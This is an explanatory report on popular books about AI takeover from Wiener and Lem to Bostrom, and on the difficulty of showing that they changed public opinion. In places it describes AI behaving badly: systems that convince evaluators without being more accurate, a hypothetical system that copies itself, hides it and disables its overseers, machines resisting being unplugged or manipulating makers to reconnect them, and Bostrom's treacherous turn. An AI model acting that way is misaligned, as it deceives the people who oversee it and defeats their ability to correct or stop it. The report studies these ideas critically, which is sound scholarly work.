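# Popular books on AI takeover since the 1960s and their effect on expert and public opinion

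## Which books are meant, and how an effect on opinion could be shown

AI takeover is the loss of human control over the future to machines. It could happen in a week or over a century, and it need not involve violence. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three of the field's founders. Since the 1960s, a small number of European and American books have presented the idea to general readers. Some of their authors wrote to warn of a takeover, and others welcomed the prospect.

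The books' effect on opinion would matter even if every one of them were wrong, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, illustrates this with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of vastly superior machines could disrupt societies in a similar way before any such machine exists.

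### The basic terms

Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the concept goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

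*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and lasting loss of its potential to develop well. Bostrom's 2002 wording, reproduced on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, has the same two parts. Besides extinction, he counted a civilisation that stagnates permanently and one that reaches full technological power in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" form. By "humanity" he meant intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. A reader could therefore accept the definition and still hold that the replacement of humans by thriving machine descendants would not be a catastrophe, which matters for some of the books. Below, existential risk means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of human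 beings, a narrower sense that is closer to the one in most surveys.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It can fail even when nobody gives a bad order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fit its training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended.

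Policy writing tends to use the phrase "loss of control" where the popular books describe a takeover. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the phrase covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control is active when the systems undermine oversight, and passive when people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds a scale of severity, from "deviation", which does little harm and is easy to stop, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and hard to reverse. Only the strict kind amounts to a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that AI could also disrupt society so badly that people lose control without any machine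 gaining it, but the term does not cover this case.

### Framing, and four ways to frame a takeover

Two authors who agree that machines may end up in charge can still tell readers quite different things, because they frame the issue differently. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them stand out, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those responsible and what to do. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned them as atheist aggressors and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

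Books on AI takeover use four main framings. In the literal-instruction framing, the machine follows its orders to the letter, and the result is not what people wanted. For example, a city asks a machine to end traffic jams, and the machine closes the roads. Blame falls on whoever wrote the order, and the remedy is to specify goals better or to build machines that check what people meant. Researchers now study a version of this as "goal misspecification". In one case from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, giving AI systems feedback on their answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

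In the dependence framing, people hand over decisions step by step until they can no longer take them back. For example, a finance ministry might let software draft the budget for thirty years, until nobody on the staff knows how to do it. This can happen without any machine having goals of its own. Everyone who took the convenient option bears a small share of the blame, and the remedy is for people to keep making some decisions themselves, even where a machine would be faster. Jedlička objects that recent scenarios of this type leave out conflict: nobody organises to stop society sliding towards disaster, which is not how people have responded to earlier technologies.

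The succession framing presents machines as humanity's heirs, with robots continuing to explore the galaxy after the last human dies. Authors who write this way often call the outcome natural or welcome, which would mean that no one is to blame and nothing needs to be remedied.

In the seizure framing, familiar from films, a machine with its own goals deliberately takes power and may kill everyone. For example, a laboratory's system copies itself to other computers, hides that it has done so, and disables the people who could switch it off. The usual remedies are to solve alignment before building such a machine, or not to build it.

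The framings overlap, because a badly worded order can give a machine a goal that it then seizes power to pursue. Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on that combination.

Wording alone can change many people's choices. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. But those subjects were answering a single question on the spot, whereas someone who reads a 300-page book over a month brings existing beliefs to it and hears other views in the meantime. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience, and this warning applies even more to books.

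### The books

The list includes books for general readers that came out in 1964 or later and whose authors worked in Europe or the United States. There must also be some evidence that many people read each book: sales, translations, a prize or frequent citation.

The starting date comes from *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book by Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. He explained in it that enough had happened in the fifteen years or so since his earlier books to justify a new one. The book passes the test of readership fairly easily. It won a National Book Award in 1965, according to the winners' list *National Book Awards*. Monoskop's online library entry, *God and Golem, Inc*, includes the publisher's description, which recommends the book to the "intellectually alert public", and lists Russian,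 Spanish and Romanian translations from the same decade. Citation is weaker evidence than any of these. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) has both *The Precipice* and *Life 3.0* among its references, which shows only that people who write about the subject for a living consult those books.

This report mainly covers nonfiction. Novels and films have reached far more people, which makes the effect of these books hard to isolate, since someone who fears a machine uprising may have got the idea from a film. The list includes two works of speculative fiction because their authors had scientific training and used the story mainly to make an argument. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote one under the pen name Olof Johannesson. Stanisław Lem, a Polish writer who had studied medicine, wrote the other.

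| Book | Year | Country | Author and profession | Main framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *God and Golem, Inc.* | 1964 | US | Norbert Wiener, mathematician | Literal-instruction |
| *Summa Technologiae* | 1964 | Poland | Stanisław Lem, writer | Dependence |
| *The Tale of the Big Computer* (fiction) | 1966 | Sweden | Hannes Alfvén, physicist | Succession |
| *Computer Power and Human Reason* | 1976 | US | Joseph Weizenbaum, computer scientist | Dependence |
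| *Golem XIV* (fiction) | 1981 | Poland | Stanisław Lem, writer | Succession |
| *Mind Children* | 1988 | US | Hans Moravec, roboticist | Succession |
| *March of the Machines* | 1997 | UK | Kevin Warwick, cybernetics professor | Seizure |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 1999 | US | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Succession |
| *The Singularity Is Near* | 2005 | US | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Succession |
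| *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | US | James Barrat, documentary filmmaker | Seizure |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | UK | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Seizure |
| *Life 3.0* | 2017 | US | Max Tegmark, physicist | Seizure, among other futures |
| *Human Compatible* | 2019 | US | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Literal-instruction |
| *Novacene* | 2019 | UK | James Lovelock, scientist | Succession |
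| *The Precipice* | 2020 | UK | Toby Ord, philosopher | Seizure |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | US | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers | Seizure |

The country is where the author worked, and the year is that of the first edition in any language. Other readers would sort a few of these books differently, but the shift is clear. Seizure is the main framing in one of the nine books from before 2010 and in five of the seven since. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sums up how verdicts on AI have changed since the 1970s in four slogans. The first two are "AI is impossible" and "AI is just automation". The later two are "AI will solve all problems", which it associates with Kurzweil in 1999, and "AI may kill us all", which it associates with Bostrom in 2014. On the list, though, hopeful and alarmed books overlap in time. Wiener's warning came 35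 years before Kurzweil's promise, and Lovelock wrote cheerfully about machine successors five years after Bostrom.

### How a book could change opinion

The most obvious way for a book to affect opinion is by changing its readers' minds, but this is also the least promising route to a measurable change in national opinion. Suppose a million American adults read a book and all of them went from unworried to worried. The country has roughly 265 million adults, so the share who worry would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way, so it would not detect the change.

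Press coverage reaches many more people than the books do, but reviews, interviews and headlines usually pass on a book's main claim without the argument for it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. The study found growing concern about losing control of AI, as well as hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. The growing concern may show that books influenced the coverage, but reporters and authors may equally have been reacting to the same advances in technology.

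A book can also have influence through very few readers, such as one who funds a laboratory or advises a head of government, almost regardless of how many others buy it. This influence would not show up in a poll, but it might be clear from letters, speeches and budgets.

Finally, authors can affect opinion by coining terms and definitions that other people use in questionnaires and laws. Entman cites research on American attitudes to AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Most people answered using the considerations that the question raised. A survey that asks about "extinction" may therefore produce worry that a survey about "errors" would not, even among people who have never opened any of the books. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025)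 makes a related argument, that narratives about AI risk constrain what officials decide and which priorities they set. It borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for such shared visions of the future. The argument is plausible, but a similarity between a book and a policy is not in itself evidence that the policy came from the book.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Events in 2025 show how hard it is to attribute a change in opinion to one book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September. If a poll had found Americans ten points more worried about AI that December than the December before, the book would be one possible cause. Another would be "AI 2027", a widely read scenario that appeared online in April; *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) names both as the leading examples of that year's revival of existential-risk claims. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and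 in October the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The scenario, the GPT-5 release and the letter are confounders, meaning things other than the book that could explain the same rise.

Surveying the book's readers would not be enough to show its effect either. If 80 percent of them are worried about AI, against 50 percent of everyone else, the gap may exist because people who already worry about AI are more likely to buy a book with that title. If 80 percent of the buyers were worried beforehand, the book did not raise that share. Public concern may even have led to the book, since publishers commission books on subjects that the public has begun to care about.

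Critics' claims about the books' influence need the same caution. *Humanity in the Age of AI* repeats a large one, the charge by Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff that the story of an imminent takeover distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

This report uses three tests throughout. The first is whether opinion moved after the book appeared, and soon enough for the book to be a likely reason. This requires polls with the same wording from before and after publication. The test is better at ruling a book out, for example when opinion began to shift a year before publication, than at showing that the book had an effect. It also misses slow effects, such as a book's influence on a student who reads it at nineteen and runs a laboratory at forty.

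The second test, exposure, is whether opinion changed more among people who encountered the book or its argument than among people who did not. The best way to test this is an experiment in which researchers choose at random who reads a passage, so that people who are already worried cannot select themselves into the group that reads it. Such experiments are less realistic, because participants read a passage on a screen instead of a book, and most experiments measure opinion minutes later. Outside the laboratory, the next best method is to ask the same people before and after.

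The third is a documented link from the text to the change, such as a minister who quotes the book, a donor who names it as a reason, or a clause that copies its wording. Only this kind of evidence is likely to reveal influence through a few powerful readers. But people may credit a book out of flattery or faulty memory, and they sometimes cite a famous one to justify a decision they had already made.

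Even a book that passed all three tests would leave open what would have happened if nobody had published it. Bostrom had defined existential risk in an academic paper twelve years before *Superintelligence*, and Good had described the intelligence explosion almost half a century before it. Someone persuaded by the 2014 book might have met the same argument elsewhere a year or two later, in which case the book may only have persuaded them sooner.

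## How books from the 1960s to the 1990s described machines taking control

Most of the ways later authors would describe a takeover were already in print by 1966. The early authors worried that machines would carry out their orders too faithfully and that people would stop checking, but they mostly did not expect machines to want power. Books that presented intelligent machines as humanity's rivals or children came mainly in the 1980s and 1990s.

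### The monkey's paw

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Norbert Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions as literally as the dried monkey's paw in a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, which supplied the book's main image. The paw grants wishes, and a father uses it to wish for £200. A man then comes from the factory where his son works to tell the parents that their son has died in an accident and that the company would like to give them £200. Wiener thought a machine told to win a war game would likewise pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had written survival into the definition of victory.

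Wiener had made the same point in a 1949 article for *The New York Times*, which never published it. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his prediction that machines will do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". In a passage that Vice reprints, he also compared the machines to a genie that will not willingly go back into its bottle and may not be well disposed to us. The 1964 book also retells a genie story, but its argument no longer depends on the machine being hostile.

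Wiener blamed people, especially the "gadget worshiper", a manager or engineer who likes machines because they never talk back and who would gladly leave a terrible decision to something else. He compared handing off the decision to using a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier has to know that he killed anyone. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as essentially intellectual laziness. He said that if people turned out to be less smart than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination.

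His remedy was to keep a person involved as a critic. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence and leave the choice to an expert linguist, and a diagnostic machine could pick out symptoms for a doctor without completing the diagnosis. He believed such arrangements would require people to think more than before.

### Wiener's argument, premise by premise

The fullest version of the argument is in an article for the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Combined with the book, it comes to this:

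1. A machine that learns can find strategies that its designers did not foresee.
2. It can act faster than people can understand what it is doing.
3. It pursues the purpose that people gave it, which may not be the one they had in mind.
4. To stop it in time, people need a way to stop it and also the information that they should.
5. Some of what it does cannot be undone.

People who give a fast machine the wrong purpose may not find out until it is too late, so they should be sure of the purpose before they switch the machine on.

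Wiener based the claim about unforeseen strategies on a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time it reviewed its past games and changed the weights to favour whatever had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

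Samuel disagreed with the lesson that Wiener drew. In a reply excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions were the programmer's own, or followed from them by rules the programmer had supplied. This was a common view at the time, and Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers much the same in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* Samuel may well have been right about the will, but Wiener's premise requires only that a program can surprise the person who wrote it. A result can do that even when it follows strictly from the program, as Samuel's defeats by his own checkers program showed. Wiener admitted that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after a little study, but the program had still surprised him.

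The premise about speed was true of arithmetic in 1960 and is true of much more now, but Wiener's best-known example hardly supports it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Nothing in this story happens quickly, and the owner could have checked the warehouse. A better example came half a century later, on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers were able to shut systems down but did not know which ones were at fault, and one attempted repair made the losses worse. Wiener had compared this predicament to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot sense the position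 of his body.

Recent readers often single out the premise about purposes. Arbesman's *The Monkey's Paw* treats it as an early discussion of alignment. The premise is strongest for machines that pursue a score, since any score short enough to write down leaves out things people care about. It looks weaker for today's language models, which take instructions in ordinary sentences and usually fill in unstated conditions. A model asked for ways to raise £200 will not suggest a fatal accident. But a system can understand what people mean without learning to pursue it, and training can give it the wrong goal, as happened with the coin-collecting agent.

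The conclusion depends mostly on whether people can intervene. If the owner can halt the factory and correct the order, a badly stated purpose wastes some bottles. Wiener considered the engineers' usual answer, the failsafe, such as a pump that fails by emptying itself instead of exploding. He accepted failsafes for dangers that somebody had already recognised but thought them of very little use against others.

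People who are late to discover the harm a machine is doing lose control for good only if the machine does something irreversible or resists being stopped. In 1964, Wiener gave no reason why a machine would resist. He relied on an irreversible act, nuclear war, and supposed that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to launch. His evidence was that he knew of nothing to contradict this. His argument explains very well how a machine could cause a disaster that nobody wanted, but it describes a takeover only if people first give the machine control of something like a nuclear arsenal.

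Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. He also noticed that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, partly because he then thought that computers would always be far simpler than brains. No machine had started a war by 1981, but Wiener had set no date for his warnings, and hardly anyone had yet put a learning machine in charge of anything important. Wiener did pass on one dated forecast from friends, who correctly expected chess machines to reach master level within 10 to 25 years. A program called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. His friends also expected people to lose interest in chess, which did not happen.

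### Handing over the government

Wiener mostly discussed one machine with one job. Stanisław Lem, who had read him, asked in *Summa Technologiae* what would happen if a machine ran the whole economy. He argued that any regulator capable of this would be a "black box", meaning that people could see its inputs and outputs, but nobody, including its designers, would know how it turned one into the other.

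Lem began with a steel mill proposed by the British management theorist Stafford Beer, in which an electronic "brain" would keep the business alive as an organism keeps itself alive. Lem pointed out that organisms survive partly by eating other organisms. Such a mill might bankrupt all its competitors and bring down the economy by doing its job too well. In his next example, the government puts a larger black box in charge of the mills, with the task of keeping living standards high. The box calculates that population growth will lower them. It finds a harmless chemical that reduces the number of days on which women can conceive, and plans to add it to the drinking water in secret, because people who knew would drink from wells instead.

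Lem allowed the designers two precautions. The box must publish its plans, and a board of human advisers can stop them. The board stops the water plan. Later the box detects that births fall as people use a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it recommends the medicine. The board approves it because its scientists find no effect on fertility in animal tests. The tests miss the effect because the medicine reduces fertility only in combination with a mutation caused by a baldness remedy, and the animals have not taken that remedy.

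The box pursues its target using a correlation. It has no information about genes and does not deceive anyone. The board has no good policy, because the box can't regulate anything if too many of its plans are stopped, and stopping only the plans that look harmful would let through harmful ones that look harmless. Lem thought that after a century of this, every sixth child might be born with a short tail, or the population might have become less intelligent, since clever people are harder to regulate.

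In this story, society makes the mistake of giving up the burden of deciding its own future, and nobody plots against humanity. Lem dismissed the revolt of the machines as a modern version of a medieval myth about demons. He proposed using black boxes to study societies and leaving the decisions to people. This solution is less convincing than his account of the problem, because people who choose between policies that a black box has worked out may be no better informed than the board that approved the tooth medicine.

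Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* discusses Lem alongside Ray Kurzweil and presents some form of human obsolescence as necessary to avoid decay. That reading may suit Lem's chapters on rebuilding the human body, but it fits his chapter on government poorly, because people remain in charge there. Lem did write about a superior machine in *Golem XIV* (1981), where a computer built for the American military loses interest in strategy and lectures people on humanity's limitations.

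The society in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén, 1966) does the opposite of what Lem advised. The narrator is a historian in the far future, and the opening chapters leave it unclear whether the narrator is a person or a computer. The historian is sure that the purpose of evolution was to produce the computer. In this account, nature could not make computers directly out of minerals, so it had to take a long detour through life and human beings.

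People hand over control because each step is convenient. In the historian's words, computers "relieved mankind of the burden of thought itself". Computers replace teachers, then judges, then doctors. The government approves a new administrative computer whose wiring diagram no minister can read, and discovers too late that it has abolished itself. Every citizen then becomes a member of parliament. The bills are too complicated to follow, so people install a device called the automatic voter, which votes yes to whichever proposal the computers rank first. Anyone may switch it off without penalty.

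One day the network fails worldwide. Within a year most people have died of hunger and cold, and the survivors have to take axes from museums. When they get the computers running again, they try to work out what went wrong. One theory is that a computer sent a faulty signal that cut off its own power, so it could not send the correction. Another is that the administrators had abolished every job except their own and then fought each other for control of the machines.

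The survivors conclude that human beings were the weak point. They automate computer maintenance, because frightened technicians had neglected or smashed the machines. Then they automate computer manufacturing, because engineers might go on strike. Eventually about a hundred linked machines can extract raw materials and build copies of themselves, so computers no longer depend on people.

The historian justifies all this with the "Sociological Complexity Theorem", a proof that human brains are too slow to organise a changing society. Planning one is like making a three-day weather forecast that takes more than three days to calculate, because society has changed by the time planners understand it. The argument has some force, and Alfvén clearly enjoyed mocking politicians. But in his story, dependence on machines causes the catastrophe, and the survivors respond by depending on them even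 more. The historian calls this progress, though it reads as a defeat. Alfvén mocked both sides and proposed no remedy.

### Decisions that no machine should make

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that Weizenbaum thought ELIZA solved a limited problem, but many people took it for a general solution to getting computers to understand language. Some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy. Weizenbaum wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* in large part as a reaction to these responses.

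Weizenbaum's book depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. As the Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, deciding is computation, which people can program, while choosing takes judgment. *Judging Computation* quotes Weizenbaum conceding that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, but he held that "they ought not be given such tasks". Because this is a claim about what computers should do, a better computer would not refute it. He also held that human thought does not reduce to logic, a claim that progress in AI could count against. *The Limits of Computation* returns to this argument in the light of ChatGPT.

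In Weizenbaum's account, people lose control of computer systems gradually, without any machine seizing it. Programmers add to a large program for years and then leave, until nobody understands the whole program, and the institution keeps relying on it because it has no other way to do the work. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people might understand their machines too late, and wrote that this had already happened. He held scientists and officials responsible, since they could use the system to avoid blame, and his remedy was to refuse to build certain things.

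Weizenbaum's tests for which projects to refuse are the weakest part of his argument. Stephen Downes cites two of them from one of Weizenbaum's articles. The first rules out projects that would disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The second rules out projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes finds the basis for these tests weaker than the general case for moral limits on science. The second test looks weak because hundreds of millions of people now use speech recognition on their phones, and almost any important invention has side effects that nobody could entirely foresee.

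Three scientists at Stanford reviewed the book in 1976. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, was fairly friendly and thought that even readers it did not alarm could use it to sharpen their moral criteria. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) called it a "mosaic" in a review he sent to *The New York Times*. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", titled his review "An Unreasonable Book" and found the book moralistic and incoherent. Buchanan took the book to be about the immorality of giving computers work that only people should do. A reader could form strong views on automated judges from it without considering whether humanity might lose control of its future.

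The Europeans Lem and Alfvén imagined handing over an entire state to machines, while the Americans Wiener and Weizenbaum concentrated on particular uses, such as launching missiles or treating patients. Four books are too few to establish a national difference, and the authors were not isolated from each other. Lem cited Wiener, Wiener worked out part of his book at a seminar near Paris and wrote for a Moscow philosophy journal, and Weizenbaum was born in Berlin.

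### Machines that improve machines

Wiener devoted the middle of *God and Golem, Inc.* to machines that copy other machines. His method fed random electrical noise into an unknown circuit and a set of known ones, then used the match between their outputs to build a circuit that behaved like the unknown one. He noted that copying errors would act like mutations, so machines could evolve by natural selection, but he did not ask whether they would surpass people.

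The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine," a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good opened the paper by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

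Good was certain that the explosion would follow once a machine was better than people at designing machines, but it would follow only if further improvements did not become harder to find too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself. If every later generation also improves by 10 percent, ability doubles about every seven generations without limit. If each gain is half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), ability levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Good gave no evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and his argument cannot settle it. He gave even less attention to the proviso about docility, although most of the later literature on alignment is about how to satisfy it.

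Later authors borrowed both parts from Good. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in an influential 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and the future becomes unpredictable. Bostrom also quoted it in *Superintelligence*. Good changed his own mind. In notes from 1998, which James Barrat later found, he suspected that the word "survival" in the first sentence of his paper should have been "extinction".

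Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, the building of objects molecule by molecule. Drexler expected automated engineering systems to speed up research enormously, and he discussed the dangers in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". The most famous danger is that tiny self-copying machines could consume the living world, but he also thought that advanced AI systems might accumulate enough knowledge and power to displace people who had not prepared for them. He warned that even obedient machines could be dangerous, because a dictatorship with sufficiently good ones would no longer need people as workers and soldiers and could dispose of them. Drexler wanted cooperating democracies to stay ahead in the technology, develop it in sealed laboratories and build automatic defences against its misuse.

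### Succession as progress and as defeat

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, seriously argued for a view close to that of Alfvén's historian. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots would match human intelligence within about half a century and then surpass it. They could take over without a war, because they would cost less to produce and maintain than people and would not tire. Firms and countries that used them would outcompete the rest, until the machines could run and reproduce the whole economy without help. He thought even benevolent machines would threaten human existence, because they would compete with people for the same place in the world.

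Moravec blamed nobody for machines taking control, since he regarded them as humanity's descendants, of whom people could be proud. He thought people who wished to join them could have their minds transferred to a computer. He described a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a machine.

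Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, made a similar forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997) and was appalled by it. He began by imagining a 2050 in which machines rule and keep human beings as labourers. He argued that people dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, that machines may soon be more intelligent than people, and that machines will therefore dominate in turn. But evolution gave human beings a drive to survive and compete as well as intelligence, and Warwick would have to show that machines will acquire something similar. He responded to his forecast the next year by having a surgeon implant a chip in his arm, and went on to argue that people should merge with machines to keep up.

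In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil gave a happier account in which humans merge with machines. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain in computing power by about 2019, machines to claim convincingly to be conscious by 2029, and no clear difference to remain between humans and computers by 2099. Nobody loses control to machines in this account, because the two have merged. The book also contains one of the bleaker warnings about dependence on machines, a passage from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician whose letter bombs killed three people. It describes how humanity could drift into such reliance on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil took the danger seriously but thought that giving up the technology would be worse.

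Moravec and Warwick largely agreed about what would happen, but disagreed about whether the winning machines would be humanity's relatives. Moravec counted them as children because they would inherit human culture. But parents do not normally expect their children to drive them out of existence, and the comparison is consoling only if the machines go on caring about something that people cared about. Drexler had made the best objection two years before *Mind Children* came out, when he argued that winning a competition proves only that the winner is good at competing. Some machine successors might still be worth having, but competition alone gives no reason to expect those.

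Philosophers and scientists who reviewed the hopeful books also questioned whether a machine could have a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing *Mind Children* in *The New York Review of Books*, doubted that computation could produce one. In the same magazine in 1999, the philosopher John Searle argued against Kurzweil that manipulating symbols does not by itself make a computer understand or feel anything. If they were right, a world of uploaded people might contain no conscious beings, which would remove the reason to welcome machines as humanity's successors. Machines could still take over, since they could outmanoeuvre people without feeling anything.

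These books allow only a modest comparison between the United States and Britain. In the 1980s and 1990s, the two prominent authors who welcomed the idea of machines succeeding humans, Moravec and Kurzweil, worked in the United States, and the one who dreaded it worked in England. However, Moravec was born in Austria, and Lovelock's *Novacene*, a later book from Britain, was cheerful about the prospect.

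### Robots and the apocalypse

*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, offers the best-known interpretation of the hopeful books. Geraci compared popular writing on robotics and AI, above all by Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers feel trapped in a corrupt world and a weak body, and expect a transformation that will soon bring a perfect world and immortal bodies. In the modern books, mind uploading takes the place of resurrection. Geraci, who had spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, also argued that such books win prestige and public support for research.

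The parallel with religion is convincing for Moravec and Kurzweil. It works less well for Warwick, whose new world is a prison camp. The hopeful authors were also not the only ones to draw on religion. Wiener put God in his title, compared the misuse of automation to sorcery, and drew his central warning from tales about magic.

A religious pattern also doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. An idea that attracts people because it promises eternal life may still be true, just as a doctor who profits from an operation may be right that the patient needs it. Geraci's account gives readers a reason to distrust the authors' confidence, especially when they predict dates within their own lifetimes, but judging the forecasts themselves requires checking them.

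Some of the books' predictions are easy to check. Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a personal computer to reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech built such a supercomputer in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card that cost less than $1,000 was as fast. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 2,000 times higher, and $1,000 hardware in 2019 was less than a hundredth as fast as that.

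## How books from 2000 to 2026 described machines taking control

Norbert Wiener never explained why a machine would fight its operators, and Kevin Warwick assumed that intelligent machines would want to dominate because people do. In the 2000s, a few researchers worked out a reason that does not require machines to resemble people, which is that a machine will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, if nobody can stop it. Two books published in 2013 and 2014 introduced this idea to general readers, and AI takeover has mainly been described as machines seizing control ever since.

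### One danger among several

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave superintelligent machines only a few pages in *Our Final Century* (2003). He wrote that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. His main concern was engineered diseases, which a small group or one careless laboratory might release.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) again predicted that people would merge with their machines. His date for the transformation, 2045, still appears in reading guides such as Five Books' *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books*. The book is optimistic, and Kurzweil thought people could defend themselves against engineered viruses and self-copying nanomachines. But he conceded that no technical defence would hold against a hostile superintelligence, which could always find a way round measures designed by less intelligent minds. He hoped that machines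 raised in a free and tolerant society would share its values.

James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, opens *Our Final Invention* (2013) with a machine called the Busy Child, which is rapidly improving itself on a supercomputer. Its makers disconnect it from the internet as a precaution, and it starts working out how to get them to reconnect it. Barrat took the machine's motive from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist he interviewed. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being unplugged because it can't win games once it is off, even though nobody has given it a wish to live.

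Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) adopted the idea but disliked the word. He noted that filing a tax return helps people with most of their other aims, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### The case in *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these ideas into an argument that critics could take apart. He spread it over several chapters. Put together, it comes to this:

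1. Once machines do most of the work of improving machines, their ability could grow very fast.
2. The first project to reach superintelligence could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means a big enough lead in technology and other resources to take over the world.
3. A machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to survive, to keep that goal and to acquire resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
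5. A machine with goals that its makers would reject has reason to behave well until it is too strong to stop, and then to strike (the treacherous turn).
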